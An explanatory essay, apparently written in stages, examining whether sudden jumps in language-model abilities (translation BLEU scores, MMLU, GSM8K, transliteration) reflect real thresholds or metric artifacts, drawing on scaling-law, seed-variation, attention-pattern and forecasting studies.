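In this approximation, the exact-match rate is the BLEU score raised to the tenth power. GPT-3's best BLEU score for translating Romanian to English was 40 out of 100, or 0.4, which would correspond to one exact match in about 10,000 sentences. All eight GPT-3 models would have scored close to zero under exact match, and someone who saw only those scores might have concluded that none of the models could translate.

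The exponent of 2.5 also stays the same for sentences of any length, whereas the exponent for exact match grows with every word. Schaeffer and colleagues call BLEU a sharp metric because it drops noticeably when the error rate rises from 5% to 10%. By the formula, that rise lowers BLEU from 88 to 77, while it lowers exact match on 25 words from 28% to 7%. BLEU therefore magnifies changes in word accuracy, but much less than exact match does.

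The four hypothetical models used earlier to illustrate the metric explanation had losses per token of 1.00, 0.32, 0.10 and 0.03. If each word is one token, their BLEU scores would be about 8, 45, 78 and 92. The score rises sharply between the first two models, but the smallest model is already clearly above zero, and there is no flat stretch before the rise. A model would score as low as 2 only if it matched about one word in five.

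The formula is approximate because real errors cluster, which raises BLEU for a given word accuracy. If half the sentences were perfect and the other half gibberish, all four precisions would be about 0.5, and BLEU would also be about 0.5 instead of the 0.18 the formula gives. A good translation can also have a low $p$ if its wording differs from the reference. The formula shows only that steady progress in word accuracy should rarely produce a sudden jump in BLEU.

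### Fluent output in the wrong language

BLEU can still jump if something other than word accuracy changes. A multilingual system sometimes copies the source sentence or translates it into a language nobody asked for, which is called off-target translation. Suppose a share $r$ of the outputs is in the right language and the rest match nothing in the references. Each precision is then multiplied by $r$, so

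$$\text{BLEU} \approx (rp \cdot rp^2 \cdot rp^3 \cdot rp^4)^{1/4} = r\,p^{2.5}.$$

With $p = 0.8$, BLEU is about 6 if 10% of the outputs are in the right language and about 52 if 90% are. A system could therefore go from apparently useless to good without getting better at choosing words within that language.

Off-target output was a known fault of translation between unseen language pairs by the late 2010s. *A Brief Survey of Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Dabre, Chu and Kunchukuttan, 2019) mentions an early remedy by Ha and colleagues, who filtered the network's possible next words to force its output into the desired language. *Improving Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation and Zero-Shot Translation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2020) measured how much the fault harms translation.

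The researchers trained networks on about 55 million sentence pairs, each linking English with one of 99 other languages. They then tested all 15 pairings of Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, French, German and Russian, none of which were in the training data. When asked to translate French into German, the basic network copied one sentence unchanged and turned another into English with scraps of French, including the non-word "consultedés". The researchers used language-detection software to measure how often the output was in the right language.

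The last column of the table divides BLEU by that share. If the formula with $r$ holds, the result estimates what the system would score if it always used the right language.

| System | BLEU | Right language (%) | BLEU divided by share in right language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network, 110 million parameters | 3.97 | 36.04 | 11.0 |
| Basic network after further training | 10.11 | 86.08 | 11.7 |
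| Largest network, 254 million parameters | 5.24 | 47.91 | 10.9 |
| Largest network after further training | 14.08 | 87.68 | 16.1 |
| Pivot translation with single-pair systems | 12.98 | 84.87 | 15.3 |

The further training, on sentences the networks had translated themselves, raised the basic network's BLEU score by about six points. Its figure in the last column hardly changes, so nearly all of that gain came from using the right language more often. In the largest network, the last column also rises, from 10.9 to 16.1, which suggests the translations themselves improved too. Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.92 between language accuracy and BLEU, and concluded that fixing the language largely explains the improvement.

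The measured shares are probably a little too low. Pivot translation should rarely produce the wrong language, because its second step translates from English into a language the system was trained on, yet it scored only 85%. Some of the remaining 15% may be the detector's mistakes.

These networks provide little evidence that the ability to translate into the right language appears suddenly as networks grow. Doubling the layers in one design, which increased its size from 103 to 141 million parameters, raised language accuracy from 31.6% to 39.4% and BLEU from 3.5 to 4.7. But that is a very narrow range of sizes, so a sudden change could still occur outside it.

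Later researchers continued to report language accuracy beside BLEU. *Understanding and Mitigating the Uncertainty in Zero-Shot Translation* (2022) reports both for 20 unseen language pairs from a collection of TED talks. Its two remedies, cleaner training data and a restricted vocabulary, improved translation for the unseen pairs without making it worse for the trained pairs. This fits the view that choosing the output language is partly separate from translating.

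Producing the right language and translating well aren't fully separate, though. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) changed only how the system searches for an output, giving more weight to text in the requested language. On Zhang and colleagues' dataset, off-target output fell from 65.79% to 25.34%, but BLEU rose by only 0.9 points on average. The share in the right language more than doubled, so by the formula, BLEU should have more than doubled too. A gain of 0.9 would fit that only if the starting score was below 1, and Zhang and colleagues' networks started at about 4. Many of the outputs that moved into the right language were therefore probably poor translations. A system that picks the wrong language for a sentence may also be less able to translate it.

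### What this means for GPT-3's jump

The formula with $r$ can help interpret GPT-3's scores for prompted translation, which rose steadily as the model grew when the prompt included 64 examples but jumped when it contained only an instruction. If the examples' only effect was to make the model respond with a translation in the right language, dividing the instruction-only score by the 64-example score would give the share of instruction-only responses that were usable.

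From Romanian to English, that share is about 0.1 for the models with 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, 0.5 at 2.7 billion, 0.2 at 6.7 billion and 0.5 for the two largest. From English to German, it is 0.1 at 1.3 billion, 0.6 at 2.7 billion, 0.4 for the next two models and 0.8 for the largest. The inferred share rose about fivefold between 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, but word accuracy can't have changed much, because the score with examples rose only from 29 to 33 for Romanian to English and from 17 to 21 for English to German.

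These shares are inferred from rounded scores, not counted from outputs. The examples may also have improved the wording, for instance by showing the style of the references, which would make the shares too low. Still, the shares support the earlier suspicion that the jump comes mainly from the model responding with a translation more often, not from a sudden gain in its ability to translate.

The choice of output language can act as a threshold. Translation systems usually search for the most probable output, so if English text is slightly more probable than German for most sentences, the system will mostly write English. A small shift in the probabilities could then switch many sentences to German at once. Johnson and colleagues saw something similar when they blended the markers for two target languages and the output switched abruptly at around the halfway point.

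A jump of this kind wouldn't come from BLEU, since human readers would also see the output change from English to German. But the probability of a correct German translation could have been rising smoothly. That would support the metric explanation only if picking the most probable output is part of the scoring rather than part of what the system does. Users see only the output, so the change is real for them.

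### Translation loss and quality across model sizes

Several groups have fitted scaling laws to dedicated translation systems. These systems learn from paired sentences in the languages they are tested on, so they should rarely produce text in the wrong language. The fits therefore show how translation improves with scale when wrong-language output isn't a problem.

Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, trained networks to translate between English and German, using about 2.2 billion sentence pairs so that a lack of data wouldn't limit the results. They varied the sizes of the encoder and the decoder separately. Total size alone didn't predict the loss, but this formula did:

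$$L = L_\infty + \frac{C}{N_e^{\,a}\, N_d^{\,b}}.$$

Here $N_e$ and $N_d$ are the numbers of parameters in the encoder and decoder, and $L_\infty$ is the loss that no increase in size can remove. The researchers fitted $L_\infty$ and the constants $C$, $a$ and $b$ to each test set. They used networks in which only the encoder or only the decoder grew, then used the fitted formula to predict the losses of networks in which both grew. The formula accounted for 99.8% of the variation in those losses, although some of these networks were larger than any used for the fit.

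The link from loss to translation quality depended on how the researchers had built the test set. If the reference was originally written in the target language, BLEU rose smoothly as the loss fell, following

$$\text{BLEU} = c\,L^{-k},$$

with positive constants $c$ and $k$. If the source sentence was the original and a translator had written the reference, larger networks still had lower loss, but beyond a certain size their BLEU scores got worse. The trained metric BLEURT showed the same pattern, so the decline isn't just a quirk of matching words.

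Ghorbani and colleagues point out that translated text tends to be simpler and less varied than text written from scratch, so a network needs less capacity to predict it. That explains why enlarging the network soon stops reducing the loss on translated references, but not why the translations get worse. The search settings may have contributed to the decline, since the researchers tuned them for one medium-sized network and used them for all the others.

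The power law for BLEU also can't rule out an emergence threshold. Ghorbani and colleagues say that it describes high-quality networks, and they report deviations for smaller networks and for networks early in training. A threshold would appear at the low end of the curve, where these networks fall.

Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, extended this work to networks that learn two language pairs at once. They trained more than 200, with between 20 million and 1 billion parameters. For each pair, the loss followed

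$$L(N) = \beta N^{-\alpha} + L_\infty.$$

Changing each language pair's share of the training mixture changed $\beta$ but left $\alpha$ and $L_\infty$ roughly the same. A pair that supplied only 5% of the examples had a higher loss at every size, but improved with size according to roughly the same exponent as a pair that supplied 95%. The researchers saw no size at which the 5% pair suddenly began to improve.

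ChrF compares short sequences of characters instead of words, so a word with the right stem and the wrong ending still gets partial credit. When the same translations were scored with ChrF, the score rose almost in a straight line as the loss fell. For BLEU, a loss of $L$ per token gives $p = e^{-L}$ and therefore a score of about $e^{-2.5L}$, which suggests a slightly curved relation. Over the range of losses in such experiments, a straight line, a power law and an exponential can all look similar, and none of them contains a jump.

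The graphs in Fernandes and colleagues leave out "zero-shot behavior", so they don't show whether languages without training examples follow the same smooth law. Both studies used hundreds of millions of sentence pairs per language pair to train their networks. Together they provide strong evidence that translation improves gradually for language pairs with plentiful training data, but little evidence about unseen pairs and none about a general model that has to infer its task from a prompt.

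### When loss and quality disagree

A third study used a model closer to a general language model. In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) trained a 3-billion-parameter network first on ordinary text and then on translations. They varied the amount of ordinary text but kept the network the same size, so "scale" here means the amount of data. Koyejo, the senior author of the mirage paper, is a co-author of this study.

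Besides BLEU they used COMET, a metric that relies on a network trained to imitate human ratings of translations. COMET can recognise a good translation whose words differ from the reference, which BLEU can't do. When the ordinary text suited the task, both metrics rose steadily with the number of tokens $D$ and followed

$$f(D) = \left(\log(A \cdot D^{\alpha})\right)^{\beta}.$$

If $\beta$ is 1, each tenfold increase in data adds the same number of points. The loss on the translation task fell along a power law.

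Lower loss did not always mean better BLEU and COMET scores when the pretraining text was less suited to the task. The researchers pretrained some networks on equal amounts of English and French and others on English alone, then trained both groups to translate from English to French. When there were relatively few translations to train on, more English-only pretraining kept reducing the loss on the translations, but BLEU and COMET scores fluctuated and sometimes got worse. With enough translations, pretraining made little difference.

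None of these irregular curves shows a sudden gain in ability, but they matter because the metric explanation relies on smooth loss as evidence of smooth underlying progress. Here the loss improved while translations didn't. BLEU's strictness can't be the reason, because COMET scores showed the same pattern. Isik and colleagues warn that developers who judged their data by loss alone would make serious mistakes. A smooth loss curve therefore can't prove that translation quality rose smoothly, even if it usually did.

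COMET would also be a good test for prompted translation, especially if researchers reported the share of outputs in the right language alongside it. No known study from 2025 or 2026 measures prompted translation this way across model sizes, so the GPT-3 curves from 2020 remain the main evidence.

### Transliteration from phonetic symbols

The BIG-Bench task of turning phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling is the best counterexample to the metric explanation among translation-like tasks. Wei and colleagues rescored the outputs with every metric BIG-Bench provides for the task, including some that give partial credit, and performance jumped at the same scale each time.

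This was also one of the six tasks where they found that cross-entropy loss was already falling while scores stayed close to random. Schaeffer and colleagues would predict this pattern, which held among the LaMDA models up to about 10²² training FLOPs.

But at the scale where BLEU began to rise, the loss started to fall faster. Wei later called this a "large kink" that breaks the trend and would have been hard to predict. A strict metric can't have produced the kink, because loss falls with any increase in the probability of the right answer. The metric explanation depends on task loss improving smoothly, which it doesn't seem to do here.

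The jump under BLEU is weaker evidence than the bend in the loss. BLEU gives a translation partial credit for the whole words it gets right, but a word with one wrong letter earns nothing. If each word has five letters and the model gets each letter right with probability $q$, the chance of a correct word is $q^5$ and BLEU is about $q^{12.5}$. As $q$ rises from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9, BLEU goes from about 1 to 6 to 27 on its 100-point scale. This calculation is rough because models write tokens, not single letters, but it shows that BLEU can be a strict metric for spelling even though it is fairly lenient for translation. Scoring the outputs by the number of wrong letters would be a fairer test.

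The evidence for the bend also has weaknesses. Wei and colleagues identified it by looking at a graph, using results from only one family of models. The largest LaMDA model before the rise has about 29 billion parameters, and the next has 69 billion and used five times as much training computation. The amount of training text also increased at that point. The models with 1.1 to 29 billion parameters were each trained on between 132 and 142 billion tokens, while the next was trained on 292 billion and the largest on 674 billion. Some of the bend could therefore come from the extra text. Extra text can't fully explain the jump in BLEU, however, because the jump also appeared in GPT-3 models that were all trained on the same amount.

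Even a real jump in transliteration would be poor evidence about translation. Transliteration keeps words in their original order and usually has one correct answer, while translation requires reordering words and choosing among several good versions. To transliterate, a model also has to learn what the phonetic symbols stand for, and those symbols are much rarer on the web than French or German sentences. It might make little progress until it had learned most of them, then improve quickly on every word that uses them. A model learning to translate between two common languages can start with frequent words and phrases, which raise its BLEU score from the beginning.

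## Jumps that remain under continuous measures

The loss also bends on tasks other than transliteration. In their survey, Wei and colleagues made the same check on five other BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA's scores had jumped. Two of them, modified arithmetic and word unscrambling, require the model to write an answer, and the other three are classification tasks.

On all five tasks, as in transliteration, the loss was already falling while the scores were at chance. This supports the metric explanation, because the models were improving before their scores rose. But on the two written tasks, the loss also began to fall faster at the model size where the scores began to rise sharply. This supports emergence, though the bend has the same weaknesses as the one in transliteration.

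The classification tasks raise a different problem, because a falling loss needn't mean that a model is getting better at choosing the right option. Suppose each question has two options. A small model gives one option a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, but favors the right one only half the time. Its average loss on the correct option is about 2.3. A larger model gives both options 0.5 on every question, so its loss is 0.69. The loss on the correct option has fallen by more than two thirds, and the loss on the wrong option has fallen by just as much, but neither model chooses better than chance.

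Wei and colleagues saw this pattern in all three classification tasks. Among the smaller models, loss fell with scale on both the correct and incorrect options. The two losses separated only at the scale where accuracy rose. The researchers attribute the earlier drop in both to larger models giving less extreme probabilities, so some of the improvement that did not show up in accuracy was not improvement at picking the answer. One of the three tests had only 32 questions, so its curves are noisy.

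### A threshold in the training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, made this point central to their reply to Schaeffer and colleagues. They also plotted scores against pre-training loss, the average cross-entropy loss on the training text, instead of model size. A small model trained for a long time can outperform a large one trained briefly, so they considered loss a better measure of how much a model has learned.

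They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, roughly every 43 billion tokens and later tested the checkpoints on twelve datasets. On each dataset, checkpoints with the same loss had nearly the same score, whatever the size of the model.

Scores improved from the start on eight of the datasets but stayed at chance on the other four until the loss had fallen to about 2.2. These four were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. The researchers also trained 28 models of 300 million to 6 billion parameters on at most 500 billion tokens each, and all stayed close to chance on the same four datasets.

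Du and colleagues turned the pattern into a new definition, in which an ability is emergent if it is absent at higher loss and present at lower loss. For a pre-training loss $L$ and a threshold $\eta$,

$$\text{score above chance} = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $f(L)$ increases as the loss falls. With a fixed amount of training text, loss depends on model size through $L(N) = L_\infty + (N_0/N)^{\alpha}$, so a threshold in loss becomes a threshold in size:

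$$N > N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}.$$

This reproduces the kind of curve that Wei and colleagues drew. But Du and colleagues observed a gradual climb past the threshold, so "jump" is a slightly misleading word for it. The curve is flat and then bends upward, and scores on the flat part don't indicate where the bend will be. That satisfies the threshold sense of emergence, which doesn't require a sharp rise after the threshold.

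### Why guessing scores 0.75

Accuracy on MMLU marks each question right or wrong, so a flat stretch at 25% could be an artifact of the metric. Du and colleagues therefore rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors over all four options, so it runs from 0 to 2:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_{j=1}^{4} (y_j - \hat{y}_j)^2,$$

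where $\hat{y}_j$ is the probability the model gives to option $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Each of the four letters is correct about equally often in these tests. The table shows how four imaginary models would score on average.

| Probabilities the model gives | Probability of the correct option | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to A and 0 to the rest, on every question | 0.25 | 1.50 |
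| 0.7 to A and 0.1 to each of the rest, on every question | 0.25 | 1.02 |
| 0.25 to each option, on every question | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 to the correct option and 0.2 to each of the rest | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The first three models ignore the question, yet the Brier score halves between the first and the third, only because the third no longer favours A. A model that ignores the question can do no better than 0.75, so Du and colleagues count only scores below 0.75 as evidence of learning.

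In their experiment, the Brier score improved while the loss was still above the threshold, but it got no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold. The probability of the correct option also began to rise at the threshold. This second result is stronger evidence, because the probability stays at 0.25 for all three models that ignore the question, so it can't improve merely because a model stops favouring one letter.

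This helps explain how Schaeffer and colleagues got smooth Brier curves from LaMDA on tasks where accuracy had jumped. Du and colleagues think the published scores were divided by the number of options, since the smallest model's score on one task would otherwise be implausibly good. If so, giving every option equal probability would score 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the one with four and 0.16 on the one with five. Only the largest LaMDA model did better.

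A curve can fall smoothly through the guessing level with nothing on the graph to mark the crossing. If Du and colleagues have reconstructed the scaling correctly, both groups' observations hold. The Brier score improves smoothly with size, but for most of that improvement the models do no better than assigning equal probability to every answer. This undercuts the idea that the smaller models could already partly do the task. I don't think it refutes the smooth curves, because someone could still try to extend them past the guessing level.

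Du and colleagues make a similar objection to a study led by Xia, which found that the probability of correct options increased smoothly on almost all of BIG-Bench. The probability of incorrect options also rose in that study, and the two probabilities diverged only late in training.

The evidence for the threshold comes from Du and colleagues' own models. They checked the general link between loss and scores on two public model families, LLaMA and Pythia, but couldn't test for the threshold in either. The largest Pythia model doesn't beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and LLaMA's developers hadn't released checkpoints. The value of 2.2 also depends on the training text and on how a model splits text into tokens, so it doesn't transfer to other models.

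### Word problems under exact match

The two GSM8K datasets matter most here because Du and colleagues tested them with chain-of-thought prompts. On both, scores stayed near the floor until the loss fell to about 2.2. But they scored these datasets only by exact match on the final answer, and used continuous metrics only for the multiple-choice tests. The result concerns when models start to solve word problems by writing out steps. It doesn't show when the steps begin to help, because the study didn't compare chain-of-thought prompting with direct answering.

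The metric explanation could account for this flat stretch. If a problem takes four steps and the chance of getting each step right rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.16% to 2.6%. On the 1,319 English problems, that is an increase from about 2 correct answers to 34, which is hard to see on a graph.

The correlations that Du and colleagues report are weak evidence that word-problem scores were rising all along, as the metric explanation predicts. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that the score rose every time the loss fell. The correlation is −0.975 for GSM8K and −0.948 for its Chinese version, but only −0.804 for MMLU and −0.831 for C-Eval, on the same checkpoints. If the word-problem scores had stayed at the floor for as long as the MMLU scores stayed at 25%, their correlations would probably be weaker.

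However, performance on all four datasets starts to rise at about the same loss. If exact match alone created the flat stretch in GSM8K, it would be a coincidence for that stretch to end where MMLU's does, since MMLU's sharp turn remains under continuous metrics. Du and colleagues think the four tasks need a more capable model than the other eight. They could settle the question for word problems by measuring the probability of the correct final answer at each checkpoint.

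### The same model trained many times

Nearly every curve in this dispute plots one model at each size, because training large models is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models hundreds of times to look for patterns that a single run might not show. The runs differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting parameters and the order of its training data.

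In one task, transformers learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the researchers then tested them on 40 digits. The models wrote the answer backwards, with markers to help them line up the digits. In another task, models learned to count upward in sequences of up to 30 numbers and had to continue to 60. Each model size had 200 runs for addition and 250 for counting.

At many sizes, some runs produced models that handled the longer problems well and others produced models that mostly failed, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose as the models got larger. If a successful run scored 90% and a failed one 10%, for example, a graph of the average score would rise with the share of successful runs.

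| Model size | Chance of a successful run | Most common score | Average over many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| 2 | 30% | 10% | 34% |
| 3 | 60% | 90% | 58% |
| 4 | 80% | 90% | 74% |
| 5 | 95% | 90% | 86% |

The average climbs steadily, but someone who trains one model per size sees only a series of scores near 10% or 90%. With these odds, about 65% of such series would show a single clean jump from low to high, and most of the rest would go up and down. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. In the addition task, the most common score jumped at a certain size while the average rose much more smoothly. By choosing among the seeds, they could produce a sudden curve or a nearly straight one from the same task and model sizes.

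On this account, the jumps are real in one respect, since each model either learned the method or didn't. The odds of learning it change smoothly, though they also showed some sudden changes. In the addition task, successful runs first appeared when the networks reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues take this as the minimum capacity the task needs. The networks had to be larger before most runs succeeded, so a graph with one run per size would tend to put the threshold too high.

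In a brief summary of the dispute, Berti and colleagues list the finding that curves across whole populations of models are gradual. Such curves count against a single size at which every model gains an ability. They can't show that individual models improve gradually, because the average is also smooth when each model jumps at a different size.

### Two groups under a continuous metric

Exact match on a 40-digit sum is about as strict as a metric can be, so Zhao and colleagues looked for a continuous equivalent. Because one wrong digit makes the whole sum wrong, they took the highest loss on any token in each answer and averaged it over the test problems. The runs still fell into two groups on this measure, even though it has no cutoff and gives a slightly better model a slightly better score.

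This metric is arguably still severe, because it ignores every token but the worst. The researchers chose it because a few errors in a long answer would barely change the average loss. A count of wrong digits might show more overlap between the groups. But the worst-token metric doesn't multiply small errors together as exact match does, so the usual explanation for an artificial jump doesn't apply.

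They ran a similar test on Qwen2.5, a language model with 500 million parameters. Training it from scratch many times would have taken too much compute, so they replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random values and trained the whole model further, 80 times, on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored close to zero. At 10%, the runs split into one group scoring near zero and another scoring 25% or above. Above 20%, all runs scored at about the guessing level or better.

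On the 10% mixture, the loss on the MMLU answers also formed separate groups, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001). The training loss of the same 80 runs had one smooth peak. At 5%, the loss showed groups that were not visible in accuracy. The larger Qwen2.5 model (1.5 billion parameters) consistently scored near or above chance on the 10% mixture.

But guessing on a four-option test would score about 25%, so the models near zero weren't giving valid answers at all. The better group began where models at least named an option. The split therefore largely reflects whether a model had relearned the answer format, along with some recovered knowledge. Answer format probably doesn't entirely explain the corner that Du and colleagues found in MMLU. Their models were already at 25% before the corner, and they improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with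 a similar multiple-choice format.

The last task tested grammar. To turn "The dog that can bark will run" into a question, a speaker moves "will" to the front. A model that follows the simpler rule of moving the first auxiliary verb would produce "Can the dog that bark will run?" Zhao and colleagues trained 80 small models per setting on artificial English. The training questions fitted both rules, but the test questions fitted only the correct one. Three-layer models scored around 70%, so they applied neither rule consistently, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored zero. The six-layer models still split into two groups when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy.

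### Learning where to look

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of public language models, to find out why a network would acquire a method all at once. They used five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Because Pythia's developers saved checkpoints throughout training, the researchers could find when each model learned a task.

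The parts they examined are called attention heads. For each token, a head distributes weight over the tokens so far and passes on information mainly from those with the most weight. This distribution is its attention pattern. Early in training, the weight is often spread almost evenly. But to repeat a sequence of numbers, a head has to put most of its weight where the sequence appeared before.

In the repetition task, the model was given a sequence of numbers followed by most of it again, and had to supply the next number. The probability of the correct number stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. Since probability is a continuous metric, a cutoff in the scoring can't explain the rise.

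The timing of the jump varied a lot from seed to seed. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten models at each of the 160 and 410 million parameter sizes did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. This could make a jump during training look like a threshold in size, because training usually stops at a fixed point and only the models that have jumped by then have the ability.

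Baherwani and colleagues tested whether the change in attention causes the new ability or is only a by-product of it. They took the last checkpoint before a model could do the task and the first one after. They copied attention patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, one head at a time, and noted which heads most raised the probability of the correct token. When they copied the patterns of up to 16 of these heads together, the earlier model could do the task too.

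The earlier model therefore already had most of what it needed, except attention to the right parts of the input. The result also held for completing patterns, another form of repetition, and sentences such as "Priya and Sam sat down, and Sam handed the menu to", where the model has to supply "Priya". No single head was enough. The researchers mostly used a single prompt per task and picked the heads by their effect on that same prompt, which could exaggerate how much those few heads explain, though they report that the findings hold with several prompts.

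They also trained small transformers on artificial data for which they knew the ideal attention pattern. In one task, each cell in a row of coloured cells depended on three neighbouring cells in the row before. As the rows got longer, the models went longer without progress, though the rule was no harder. With 512 cells per row, they had learned nothing after 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged the attention towards the right cells, the models learned almost immediately.

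Experiments like these come closer to meeting the standard that Krakauer and colleagues set, because they change something inside the network and observe the effect. They also give real examples of sudden learning that a smooth average loss can hide.

### How much of this concerns reasoning or translation

Only one of these experiments, the GSM8K test by Du and colleagues, uses chain-of-thought prompting, and it is the only one without a continuous metric. The tasks that Wei and colleagues checked call for short answers or a choice between options. Long addition in the seed study involves a kind of step-by-step work, since each digit can depend on a carry from the one before, but the model writes only the answer. The experiments on counting, grammar and rows of coloured cells use toy tasks and small networks. Baherwani and colleagues used ordinary language models on prompts that need only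 a single-token answer, and say it is an open question whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

A model that copies numbers from a word problem into its working probably needs attention patterns like those in the repetition task. If so, learning them could be part of what makes written steps useful, though nobody has shown this for chain-of-thought reasoning. Models with 160 million parameters could already do the repetition task reliably, and they are hundreds of times smaller than the models that first gained from chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K, so an inability to copy can't be the only reason smaller models didn't gain.

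The original chain-of-thought curves for LaMDA, GPT-3 and PaLM show one model at each size, so the choice of random seed could have shifted the model size at which chain-of-thought began to help. Seed variation is less likely to explain the whole pattern, since all three families went from a small loss on GSM8K to a large gain. Retraining a 62-billion-parameter model dozens of times to check would be extremely expensive.

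None of the experiments tests translation between languages, although half of Du and colleagues' datasets are in Chinese. The closest parallel is the Qwen2.5 experiment, where runs split mainly by whether they gave a valid answer. When the prompt contains only an instruction, GPT-3's jump in translation scores also seems to come mostly from responding with a translation at all. If this varies between seeds in the same way, the odd drop at 6.7 billion parameters might just be an unlucky run. GPT-3's scores are steadier with 64 examples in the prompt, so there is no jump for these mechanisms to explain.

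## Whether the jumps can be predicted from smaller models

An ability can appear suddenly and still be foreseeable, so the threshold claim's assertion of unpredictability needs a separate test. In his 2023 post, Wei proposed testing whether researchers could use a smooth metric to forecast exact-match scores. He had seen no substantial evidence that they could, and the falling loss in his own survey hadn't enabled anyone to do so. He added that researchers can predict some behaviour from models with a thousandth of the computation, but can't predict other behaviour even from models with half of it.

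Attempts to predict the jumps from smaller models differ in how much they prove. A formula fitted to all the models, including the largest, shows only that the curve has a certain shape. In a backtest, researchers fit the formula to small models and compare its prediction with the score of a larger model that already exists. This is a harder test, but researchers can still try several formulas and keep the one that works. Recording the forecast before anyone knows the large model's score prevents this.

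### From loss to accuracy in two steps

Wei sketched the most obvious method in the same post. Researchers extrapolate from the losses of small models to predict the loss of a large one. They also use the small models to learn how score relates to loss, and then estimate the large model's score from its predicted loss.

The step from loss to score fails if all the small models score at chance. Suppose three models with losses of 2.6, 2.5 and 2.4 each get 25% on a test with four options, and the extrapolated loss of a large model is 2.0. If scores start to rise at a loss of 2.2 and gain 10 points for every further 0.1 drop in loss, the large model will get 45%. If scores start to rise at 1.9, it will get 25%. The small models' scores fit both cases equally well. Du and colleagues also concluded from their loss thresholds that extrapolating from models with higher loss can't reveal every ability.

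Researchers usually avoid the problem by fitting this step only to models that already score above chance, as *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) explains. This method therefore works only once the ability has begun to appear. Researchers can also fit the step to another developer's models, but that is risky because the training text may differ. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models with the same loss had similar abilities whatever their size, as long as they were trained on the same mix of text.

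### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI had already published a forecast that partly meets Wei's challenge. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how its researchers predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. They used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation and found that

$$-\,\text{average of } \log(\text{pass rate}) = \alpha\, C^{-k},$$

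where $C$ is training computation, $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants, and the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed. They registered their predictions before GPT-4 finished training.

The researchers left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. A graph for the third-easiest group shows a close match between predicted and actual performance. They report that the other predictions were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. They don't give the size of the prediction errors.

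This forecast was made in advance and over a very wide range of computation, but it doesn't test the threshold claim. The formula covers only problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once in many attempts, so none of the models was at zero on those problems. The average logarithm of the pass rate also doesn't determine the average pass rate. A model that solves each of two problems 50% of the time has about the same average logarithm as one that solves them 90% and 28% of the time, but their average pass rates are 50% and 59%.

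OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remain hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, accuracy had fallen as models got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

### Sampling until a small model succeeds

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, tried to measure success rates that look like zero on an ordinary test. They let a model keep answering the same question until it got one or two answers right or had made about 100,000 attempts. They then estimated the success rate by dividing the number of right answers by the number of attempts. A model that succeeds once in 20,000 attempts has an estimated rate of 0.005%, which can still be extrapolated.

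Researchers trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to forecast the success rates of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. They assumed that the rate follows $e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}$ for a model with $N$ parameters, as in the original metric argument. Their best method fitted a separate curve to each question and used the loss on the correct answer to help with the hardest ones.

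| Task | Forecast success rate (%) | Actual success rate (%) | Error relative to actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, models trained on code | 5.987 | 5.990 | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, models trained on code and other text | 4.402 | 4.279 | +3% |
| Date Understanding | 0.352 | 0.346 | +2% |
| Emoji Movie, with chain of thought | 0.311 | 0.261 | +19% |

The 0.05% error in the paper's abstract is the best of four results. A simpler curve fitted to the average over each test was off by 9% to 21%. The forecasts also covered only a small increase in computation. The researchers trained each model on up to 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model used only about 2.6 times as much computation as the next largest. They say they made the coding forecast before training began, but they published it together with the result.

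Hu and colleagues found other tasks that didn't follow the formula. In a set of eight BIG-Bench tasks with deliberately unusual patterns, five improved faster and faster relative to the formula as models grew, so extrapolating from the small models would have given forecasts that were too low. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed all 100,000 attempts. The researchers fitted curves to these tasks afterwards and didn't try to forecast them.

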